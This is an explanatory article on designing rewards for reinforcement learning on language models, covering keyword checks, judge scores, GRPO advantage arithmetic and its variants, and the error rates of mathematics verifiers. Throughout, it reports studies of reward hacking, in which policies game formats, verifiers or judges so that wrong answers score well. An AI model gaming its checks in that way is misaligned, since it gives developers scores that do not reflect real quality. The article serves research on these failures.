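# Designing reward functions for reinforcement learning on language models: keyword checks and judge-scored coherence

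## What a reward is in language-model training

In reinforcement learning on language models, the model writes text, a scoring procedure gives that text a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learned to predict words from an enormous body of writing and often to imitate example answers. The model can already produce fluent text on almost any subject by then, and reinforcement learning changes which fluent text it tends to produce.

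The reward function is the procedure that scores a model's output, and the reward is the score. For a sum, the reward function can be a few lines of code that check the answer. Nobody has such a program for medical advice, an explanation or a short story, so developers substitute something they can compute: a search for certain words, a second language model's rating of the text, or a mixture of the two.

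### From a prompt to a change in the weights

Given the prompt "Can I have a drink with my sleeping tablets?", the model under training, called the policy, writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt usually yields a different response each time. The reward function then assigns a number to the finished response.

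The last step is to update the model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that its behaviour depends on. The training algorithm calculates which direction to change each weight to make the sampled tokens more probable. It moves the weights slightly in that direction if the response scored well, and in the opposite direction if it scored badly. To determine whether a score is good or bad, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, compares it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

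One such round changes the model very little, so developers run many. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on 32 questions per step, with 16 responses to each, for 10,400 steps, or more than five million scored responses in total. Over the run, the model's single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward function affects the weights only through the number it returns. If a program gives a reward of 1 to responses containing the word "dangerous", training reinforces whatever the policy wrote in those responses, regardless of why the developer chose the word.

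This kind of training can also strengthen only what the policy already sometimes produces. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve, and that a model whose scores are all at the minimum or the maximum will gain nothing. It also advises choosing tasks that are hard to guess, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound answer.

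### The goal and the proxy

The developer of a health assistant wants answers that keep people from harm. No program measures that, let alone five million times, so training uses a proxy reward. This is a number the developer can calculate with little compute and hopes will rise and fall with the intended goal.

A proxy can reward a bad response, such as a lucky guess (a false positive), or fail to reward a good one (a false negative). OpenAI's *Graders*, a companion guide to scoring procedures, gives examples of false negatives. A program that requires an exact string match gives no credit for "1" when the reference answer is "1.0", or for an abbreviated state name when the reference answer is the full name.

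These errors matter more when they follow a pattern. Random errors, such as scoring the same answer 6 one time and 8 the next, partly cancel over thousands of samples. But when certain wording reliably raises the score, every response with that wording collects undeserved reward, and the update makes the wording more common. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents this for mathematics verifiers, which are programs or models that decide whether a response is correct. On a fixed set of answers, verifiers built from language models were considerably more accurate than hand-written matching rules. But they also accepted wrong answers that contained certain patterns, and policies in training learned to exploit those patterns, which inflated the reward. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward.

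Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. It requires no cunning from the model, because the update reinforces whatever scored well. *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument*, a LessWrong post about a small GRPO testbed, gives a simple example. The experimenter rewarded only the format of the answers, and the format score rose from 0.438 to a perfect 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

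DeepSeek's researchers reported a less artificial case, in which they trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness and plotted the reward beside the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. As the reward rose, programming performance fell. They attributed this to the policy learning to satisfy biases in the reward model. The chart alone leaves some doubt, though, because they had built the reward model entirely from questions that required no special reasoning. A policy could lose programming skill under such a reward without becoming less helpful on those questions.

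To tell reward hacking from improvement, a developer needs a second score that the policy is not trained to maximize. If this score is more trusted than the training reward, it is called a reference reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference and trained smaller scorers on its preferences. A policy trained against a 14-billion-parameter scorer that did not reason before scoring showed severe reward hacking when the large model assessed it. A policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter scorer that did reason received good scores from the large model. The reference was itself a language model, which the researchers acknowledged by putting "gold-standard" in quotation marks, so a policy that scored well might still disappoint a human reader.

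### Where the number comes from

Developers commonly get rewards from a reward model trained on human preferences, a rule-based check, a judge, or a judge that scores against a rubric.

A reward model is a language model retrained to output a number instead of text. It is trained on human choices between two responses. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that people are asked only which response is better because they are inconsistent when they assign scores. For a prompt x, a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, the usual training loss is −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Once trained, the reward model can score new responses without human raters.

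Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the best-known use of this method, OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked the model's outputs. The team trained a reward model on those rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, and then trained the policy against it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that GRPO later simplified. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues note that this result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than human values in general.

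A rule-based check is an ordinary program. DeepSeek used one to compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or to run submitted code against test cases, and added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. The simplest rule-based check is the keyword check, which gives a reward of 1 if chosen words appear in the response and 0 if they do not. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same score. It tests only the surface of the text, so *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) groups it with profanity filters and exact-format constraints. Commercial training services have sold ready-made checks of this kind. OpenAI's string-check grader can test whether an output contains a given piece of text, with or without matching capitalization, and Microsoft's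 *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists string checks among its options. OpenAI is now withdrawing its graders, along with the fine-tuning workflow they belong to.

A judge is a language model instructed in ordinary prose to score or compare responses. Changing its standard can be as easy as editing a sentence of its instructions, whereas changing a reward model's standard requires retraining. In one set-up from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 to 10, and the rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, served as the reward. OpenAI's version limits scores to the permitted range and counts a reply that is not a number as 0, so a good response can lose its reward because the judge's output was malformed. The line between judges and reward models is not sharp, since researchers also fine-tune judges on preference data, as in the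 experiment with gpt-oss-120b.

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for one prompt or one kind of task. The judge marks the criteria one by one. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. In one version of their method, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. They point out that a rubric whose only item is "matches the known answer" is just a rule-based check.

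### A short history

Researchers first used human preferences as a reward for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and had extended the technique to summarising text by the end of the decade. InstructGPT made it a general method for training language models in 2022. DeepSeek-R1 shifted attention to rule-based rewards in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers used no neural reward models for mathematics, code and logic. They reported that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. They did use reward models for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer exposure risked hacking. Such rules could not score open-ended writing, which has no answer key, and counting shared words was a poor substitute. In *Semantically-Aware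 Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model. When they rewarded overlap with a reference text, GPT-4's average rating of the model's answers fell from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5; when they used a small scorer trained on quality ratings instead, it rose to 3.98. Judge-based rewards for open-ended writing spread during 2025 and 2026, increasingly with rubrics, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates the emergence of rubrics as working reward signals to those years. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all large Chinese models, although the reports often document the practice only in part. The criteria for GLM-5's conversational data include coherence. DeepSeek reports using a text-generating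 language model as the reward model for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4's training.

### Four answers about alcohol and sleeping tablets

Suppose a developer wants a model to warn users about drinking alcohol with sleeping tablets, and builds a reward from two parts. A keyword check pays 1 if the answer contains "dangerous" and 0 if it does not. A judge then adds a coherence score, a rating from 0 to 10 of how well the text hangs together. Nothing about this design is exotic. OpenAI's graders include a string check for the word, a model grader for the rating, and a "multigrader" that combines the two with a formula. In answer to the question about having a drink, the policy produces four responses:

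- **A:** "No. Together they can stop your breathing."
- **B:** "Dangerous dangerous risk avoid."
- **C:** "This is not dangerous; a glass or two is fine."
- **D:** "This is dangerous, as both slow your breathing."

A careful person, such as a pharmacist, would reward A and D. Both tell the user that the combination is unsafe and correctly explain that alcohol and sleeping tablets each depress breathing, and do so more strongly together. A pharmacist would not mind that A never uses the word "dangerous". B uses the vocabulary of a warning but makes no statement, so a worried user could not tell from it what to avoid or why. C is the only answer that could kill someone, even though it is grammatical, calm and easy to follow.

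## How GRPO turns scores into weight updates

GRPO determines how much each reward changes the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm as a way to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with fewer computing resources. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and must be trained alongside it. Instead of using a value model, GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and uses their average reward as the baseline.

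### One step on the sleeping-tablet question

Suppose the group is the four answers about alcohol and sleeping tablets, and the keyword check for "dangerous" is the only reward. Answer A ("No. Together they can stop your breathing.") doesn't contain the word, so it scores 0. The other three score 1, including the string of warning words (B) and the assurance that a glass or two is fine (C). The average is 0.75, so A is 0.75 below it and the others are 0.25 above.

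GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. To get it, square each difference, average the squares and take the square root, which gives 0.43 here. The result of the division is the advantage:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the response's reward, m is the group's mean and s is its standard deviation. A gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each. The update therefore pushes a correct warning down three times as hard as it pushes up the answer that could kill someone.

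Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. In C, the word "fine" gets the same +0.58 as the word "dangerous", because the calculation doesn't track which words earned the reward. Over many responses, words that don't affect the reward appear in both above-average and below-average responses, so the changes to their probabilities roughly cancel, while the changes for "dangerous" add up.

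Two brakes limit the size of the change. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. GRPO maximizes the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group:

min(ρ·a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·a) − β·D

Here a is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. If the advantage is positive, the first part stops growing once ρ passes 1 + ε, so raising the token's probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability further gains nothing once ρ falls below 1 − ε. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on a variant of GRPO, gives an example at the common setting of ε = 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the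 incentive disappears, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping has an effect only when developers make several updates from the same batch of responses, because ρ is exactly 1 at the first update. The DAPO team made 16 updates per batch, whereas DeepSeek's researchers made one.

The second brake, D, penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy, then D = x − log x − 1. D is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. DeepSeek's researchers set its weight, β, to 0.04. At that setting, the penalty's downward pull on a token that has become more likely never exceeds 0.04, which is small compared with an advantage of +0.58. But the penalty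 acts in the same direction at every step, so its effect can add up.

Many developers now leave the penalty out, as the DAPO team did. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, while a rule that checks a mathematical answer does not depend on staying close to such text. This reasoning does not apply to a coherence judge, which is itself a learned model and may score unfamiliar text inaccurately.

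### Pass-or-fail rewards

When the reward is always 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on the share of the group that passes. Call it p. The mean reward is then p. A pass lies 1 − p above the mean and a fail lies p below it, so the average squared difference is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing gives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a fail. For a group of eight:

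| Passes | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | no signal | – |

(Some software divides by one less than the group size when it averages the squares. A lone pass then gets +2.47 instead of +2.65.)

Suppose a judge that rates coherence from 0 to 10 replaces the keyword check, and it gives seven responses a 7 and one response an 8. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the response with the 8 gets an advantage of (8 − 7.125)/0.33 = +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same advantages as in a group where one response solved the problem and seven did not. Judges give the same text different scores on different readings, so the extra point may be noise, but it can change the weights as much as a single correct answer.

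The division also removes information about how large a difference was. If seven scores are 2 and one is 9, the 9 again becomes +2.65. So does a 7.1 among seven scores of 7, except that most software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which slightly lowers the result.

### What the arithmetic rewards and ignores

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare pass even when the answer is wrong, which is a particular problem on hard prompts. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and the checker accepts 5% of incorrect answers. About five in six passes are then false, and a false pass that is the only pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. The advantage grows with group size, to +3.87 for one pass in 16 and +7.94 for one in 64.

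Conversely, a rare failure on an easy prompt gets a large negative advantage. If eight responses are equally good but one scores 0 because the judge's reply was malformed, that response's advantage is −2.65.

Lopsided groups don't necessarily dominate training, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, comes close to saying they do. It describes the formula as loudest on prompts that are almost decided and nearly silent on contested ones. That is true of the minority response's advantage, but in a group of eight the other seven responses get very little. Bay and Yearick (2026) work out the total in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For pass-or-fail rewards, a group's net update is the average direction that makes its passes more likely, minus the average direction that makes its fails more likely, all multiplied by the group's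 standard deviation. The multiplier is 0.50 for an even split and 0.33 for one pass in eight. With only one pass, however, the whole positive side of the update comes from a single response. If that response passed by mistake, there is no genuine pass to dilute the error.

A group whose scores are all equal gives no reward signal, because every difference from the mean is zero, though the penalty for drift, if there is one, still applies. If each response passes independently with probability p, all G scores in a group are equal with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight give no signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate over 64 attempts at each. They found that 44% of groups would have equal scores at a group size of eight, and 17%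 at a group size of 64. About 11% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, since the model had solved them every time or never.

For a keyword check, this means training stops once every response contains the word, however poor the responses are otherwise. A judge that gives 8 to anything fluent would have a similar effect. In practice, judges' scores vary, and a small variation is enough to produce full-sized advantages in a group where they would otherwise be zero.

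Adding a constant to every reward in a group changes nothing, because the mean rises by the same amount. Multiplying them all by a positive number changes nothing either, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. The DAPO team paid 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which produces exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. A developer who raises the payment for "dangerous" from 1 to 10 also achieves nothing, unless the reward has another part for the payment to outweigh. (Some methods avoid that contest by normalizing each part separately.)

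These cancellations remove some of a judge's errors. Scoring every answer two points too high doesn't change the weight update, and neither does using only the middle of the scale, as long as the relative spacing between scores stays the same. Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt still affect the weights, such as extra points for long answers or for a certain opening phrase.

### When the best of a bad group wins

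With a pass-or-fail reward, a failed response scores 0 and no group average is below 0, so a failed response can never get a positive advantage. With graded rewards, it can. Suppose a coherence score below 6 means that an answer is unacceptable, and a group receives seven 2s and a 4. All eight answers fail, but the one that scored 4 gets an advantage of +2.65, so training makes it more likely.

In *The Peril of Preference* (2025), Garg and Venkatesh, of the chip company Cerebras, consider this a basic flaw in GRPO. They argue that GRPO measures whether a response is better than the other responses to the same prompt, while the developer of a task with right and wrong answers wants to know whether it is good. They expect the trouble to be common early in training on difficult tasks, when most responses fail and the average is low. To check, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rate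 pairs of programs for correctness. In one early batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each, 18% of the responses were failures with a positive advantage. One batch from one task can't establish how common the problem is elsewhere, but the mechanism follows from the arithmetic alone.

Their remedy, CoRPO, changes the baseline. The developer chooses the lowest acceptable reward, and the algorithm subtracts either that threshold or the group's mean, whichever is higher. In the example, with a threshold of 6, the seven 2s get −4 and the 4 gets −2. All eight responses become less likely, and the 2s are pushed down harder than the 4. Once the group's mean passes the threshold, the algorithm subtracts the mean, so responses are again scored relative to one another.

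The results were mixed. On pairs of programs like those in training, where exactly one was correct, CoRPO scored 83.2% to GRPO's 87.1% when the correct program came first, and both scored 86.3% when it came second. On kinds of pairs absent from training, CoRPO scored 56% to GRPO's 50% when both programs were wrong, and 95.8% to 89.6% when both were correct. These two kinds share a test set of only 98 examples, so each gain of about six points is only a few examples. A simpler version that always subtracted the threshold scored higher still when both programs were wrong, at 64%. Garg and Venkatesh suspect that CoRPO's smaller advantages slowed its learning, because they hadn't adjusted the other training settings to match.

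Reinforcing a response that scores 4 helps the policy learn if that response is a step toward one that scores 8, which is why graded rewards are useful. The flaw matters when the response is a dead end, because the policy then learns to produce failures that score higher. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues encountered both situations in *Kevin* (2025), where they used GRPO to train a model to write fast GPU programs. Their reward was 0 for an incorrect program, and 0.3 plus the speed-up for a correct one. Progress stalled after 50 steps, which they attributed partly to programs that earned nothing despite being one small fix from working. But when they tried rewarding programs that merely compiled or ran, the policy focused on earning those rewards and produced programs that compiled without necessarily being correct.

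CoRPO has a further difficulty with coherence scores, because its threshold makes the absolute value of the judge's scores matter. A judge that consistently scores two points too high is harmless in ordinary GRPO, but in CoRPO it would raise an answer that deserves a 4 to the pass mark of 6.

### Dr. GRPO: dropping the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler change, which they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It removes two divisions from the formula.

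The first is the division by the standard deviation, which they object gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Bay and Yearick show that, for very large groups, the division changes the quantity that training maximizes from exactly the pass rate p to exactly 2·arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). An extra percentage point of success therefore raises this quantity more than twice as much on a question with a 5% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate.

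The second is the division by response length, which comes from averaging over each response's tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.38 has that penalty spread over all its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token answer. This can weaken the pressure against long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO curbed this and made incorrect answers considerably shorter, while reasoning performance held steady.

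Dropping the division by the standard deviation matters more for a judge-based reward than the Dr. GRPO experiments, which used a 1-or-0 mathematics check, would suggest. Under Dr. GRPO, seven 7s and an 8 give the response with the 8 an advantage of +0.875, while seven 2s and a 9 give the 9 an advantage of +6.125, so a stray point no longer counts as much as a seven-point difference. However, the scale of the reward matters again. Rescaling the judge's scores to between 0 and 1 makes every advantage ten times smaller, so the developer may need to change the learning rate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that even with a 1-or-0 reward, leaving out the division shrinks a lone pass's advantage nearly threefold in groups of eight and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

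The division may also be worth keeping. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, using a single adjustable number for each prompt in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts had risen to 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. However, their simulated checker never made a mistake. When a checker does make mistakes, a pass is most likely to be false on the hard prompts, to which GRPO gives extra weight.

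Dr. GRPO still subtracts the group's mean score, so responses still get zero advantage when the whole group scores the same, and the best response in a bad group still gets a positive advantage. Garg and Venkatesh note that their objection holds however the developer normalizes.

### DAPO: discarding uniform groups

DAPO addresses the groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, which contribute nothing to GRPO's update. As a policy improves, it answers more prompts perfectly, so fewer prompts in each batch are useful for training. Dynamic sampling discards these groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more, and changes how the algorithm handles long responses. On AIME 2024, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% with ordinary GRPO and 50%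 with all the changes. Adding dynamic sampling after the other changes raised the score from 42% to 50%, but its effect on its own could be larger or smaller.

The filter requires extra sampling, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns. But the DAPO team had already argued that a few very long responses usually take up most of the generation time anyway, and their run reached the same performance sooner with the filter than without it.

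Hard prompts are more difficult to handle. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a prompt the policy rarely solves usually produces a group of responses that all fail. DAPO discards these groups, so training shifts towards questions of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more responses for the hard prompts.

The remaining groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers, also give a biased estimate of the policy's pass rate. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, any such group of eight has a pass rate of at least 12.5%. The baseline is then too high, so GRPO underestimates the advantage of a correct answer. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages without removing this bias.

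DAPO keeps that division, and its filter was designed for answers that are either right or wrong. When a judge assigns the scores, the filter can select for the judge's mistakes. For example, if eight equally coherent responses all deserve a 7 and the judge scores them correctly, DAPO discards the group because the scores are identical. But if the judge mistakenly gives one response an 8, DAPO keeps the group and trains the policy on that mistake, with an advantage of +2.65 for the response that got the 8.

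## Checking answers by matching strings: what is wrongly accepted and rejected

The cheapest rewards come from programs that compare text. A program that marks mathematics answers has an answer key, and it usually works in four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response, often by looking inside a marker that the prompt asked for, such as the box command in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics.
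2. It normalises the answer and the key, which means rewriting both in a standard form, for instance without spaces or dollar signs.
3. It compares the two, either character by character or with software that can work out that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.
4. It returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

A keyword check searches the whole response for a chosen word, perhaps after converting everything to lower case. It has no answer key and doesn't extract an answer from the response.

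### How each step fails

Extraction fails when the program picks out the wrong text or finds none. If a response ends "so she pays $3 every 7 days", a program that takes the last number extracts 7 instead of 3. A program that looks only inside a box finds nothing in a response that gives the correct answer in a sentence. Accepting the right number wherever it appears avoids both mistakes, but then a wrong answer passes if the right number appears in the working.

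Normalisation can fail over trivial details. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were the Math-Verify library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With the library's default settings, white space and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. For example, it accepted the fraction ½ but rejected ½ followed by a full stop. Real models don't produce these variants at the rates Xin used, so the percentages can't be used to predict how many rewards will be wrong in a training run.

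String matching can be too strict or too loose. In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the answer key for a geometry problem was π/4, and the checker rejected 45°, which is the same angle. A checker can also reject "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". Answers in words are even harder to match. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asking whether a stopped clock or a clock that is one minute slow shows the correct time more often. The key was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the checker rejected "stopped".

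Loose numerical comparison can accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected them all when it was smaller. That tolerance may suit a physical measurement, but it rewards a miscount in a counting problem.

### Precision and recall of the "dangerous" check

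Of the four answers about alcohol and sleeping tablets, the keyword check for "dangerous" accepts B (the string of warning words), C (which calls the combination "not dangerous") and D. It rejects A, which warns that the two "can stop your breathing" without using the word. Only A and D are good answers, so B and C are false positives and A is a false negative.

Precision, the share of accepted responses that are good, is one in three here. Recall, the share of good responses that the check accepts, is one in two.

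The check accepts C because it ignores negation, and it rejects A because it can't recognise a paraphrase. Keyword checks can also match parts of words, so a search for "harm" finds it in "harmless" and "pharmacist". Matching only whole words fixes that problem, but negation and paraphrase are harder to handle. If the developer adds "stop your breathing" to the accepted phrases, A passes and recall rises to 100%, but the check would also accept "One glass won't stop your breathing." A rule that rejects answers with "not" before "dangerous" catches C, but it could also reject "This is not just dangerous but potentially fatal."

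A check's precision depends partly on how often the policy is right. If a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, its precision is 95% when the policy is right half the time but only 17% when the policy is right 1% of the time. High precision measured on a strong model's answers may therefore not hold for a weaker model, or for the same model on harder questions.

### How often mathematics checkers are wrong

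*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured precision and recall for three rule-based checkers. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 2,000 responses per set, which gave them 8,000 examples. GPT-4o labelled each response as correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher on all four sets, but recall was lower:

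| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The average recall of 86% that the study highlights is for the VERL checker, which mostly matches strings. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX and miss about half as many correct answers. All three do worst on Skywork-OR1, the most challenging of the mathematics sets. The last column comes from a separate test on a wider range of subjects, including physics and finance, in which the Hugging Face checker rejected more than half of the correct answers.

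Keyword checks don't have the same high precision. A mathematics checker compares a whole answer with an answer key, so a wrong answer rarely matches. The check for "dangerous" looks for a word that good warnings often contain, but bad ones can contain it too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and finds the same difference. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting good responses, while rules that test a stand-in for the goal can accept bad ones.

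Xu and colleagues examined only the rejections. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and marked the responses with Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker. It rejected about 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Xu and colleagues then had two language models review those rejections, and counted a response as correct only if both judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the two models on one.

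The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. There were at least a million responses in total, so the 87,000 wrongful rejections make up less than 9% of them, which is much closer to the recall figures for the other checkers.

The most common cause of wrongly rejected answers was ordinary language in the answer or the key, such as "odd" where the key said "Any odd number of participants". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). Some of the other categories are debatable. Xu and colleagues count 1.3% for 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7 as harmless differences, but a teacher who had asked for an exact answer would mark them wrong. Part of the measured error rate therefore depends on how much variation the developer wants to allow.

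### Why false negatives cost more as models improve

*From Accuracy to Robustness* also ran the Hugging Face checker on responses from models of different strengths. The checker's recall was lower for stronger models, averaging 92% for the two long-reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to complex questions that only strong models can solve, because the rules often misjudge the answers to those questions.

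Even if recall stayed constant, the checker would wrongly reject more responses as the policy improved, because more of the responses would be correct. Suppose recall is 86% and the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the policy is right 10% of the time, the checker rejects 1.4 correct responses and 90 wrong ones out of every 100 responses. If the policy is right 90% of the time, it rejects 12.6 correct responses and 10 wrong ones, so more than half of the responses that score 0 are correct.

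GRPO magnifies the effect of a wrong rejection on easy questions, because a lone failure in a group gets a large negative advantage. Suppose all eight responses solve a geometry problem, but one writes 45° instead of π/4. If the checker rejects 45°, training makes every token of that correct solution less likely. As the policy masters more questions, more of what it learns from them is how to write answers that the checker accepts.

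That can be harmless, since a policy loses little by always giving angles in radians. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put a box around the answer to satisfy Math-Verify, which also does little harm. But they also cite an experiment in which the checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. And for some correct answers, the policy would never write a form that the checker accepts, especially when the answer key is a sentence.

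On hard questions, false negatives can remove a group's reward signal altogether. If a policy solves a question 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight responses contain a correct answer. If the checker has a recall of 47% and rejects each correct answer independently, only about a sixth of groups contain one that it accepts. Rejections may cluster, though, because responses to the same question often share a format. Every response in a group can then score 0 even if several are correct.

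Xu and colleagues observed this loss when they trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 difficult questions, again using groups of eight. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response to about 50% of the questions in a batch, while the two reviewing models found none for only 35%. So on roughly 15% of the questions, the policy had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it. On average, about 20% of responses during training were false negatives. This rate is higher than in the large collection, but Xu and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard questions.

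A developer can avoid many of these errors by training only on questions with simple numerical answers, but this may leave the policy less prepared for other questions. Xu and colleagues trained one policy on simple numerical questions and another on questions that are hard to check, using Prime Verifier as the reward for both. On a test of hard-to-check questions, the first scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole gap.

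### Rechecking only what the rules reject

The rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so a developer can recheck only the rejections. *From Accuracy to Robustness* uses this hybrid design. The Hugging Face checker marks each response first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecks those that fail. A response earns the reward if either accepts it.

The small model is a poor checker by itself. On the same test answers, its recall averaged 76%, compared with 93% for the rules, partly because it reasons too much about simple cases. It was more useful for rechecking answers that the rules had rejected. It recovered about half of the correct ones, though about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. Adding this second check raised recall from 93% to 96% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98%.

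The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward and tested the best version from each run on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 41.0% before training, 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid scored 0.3 to 5.1 points higher than the rules on all six benchmarks, but training took 25.7% longer. In general science, where the rules miss more correct answers, a hybrid with a different rechecking model scored 45.0% on a graduate-level test, and the rules alone scored 41.4%. The choice of rechecking model matters, though. After the researchers fine-tuned the small model to judge more accurately, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the small model accepted.

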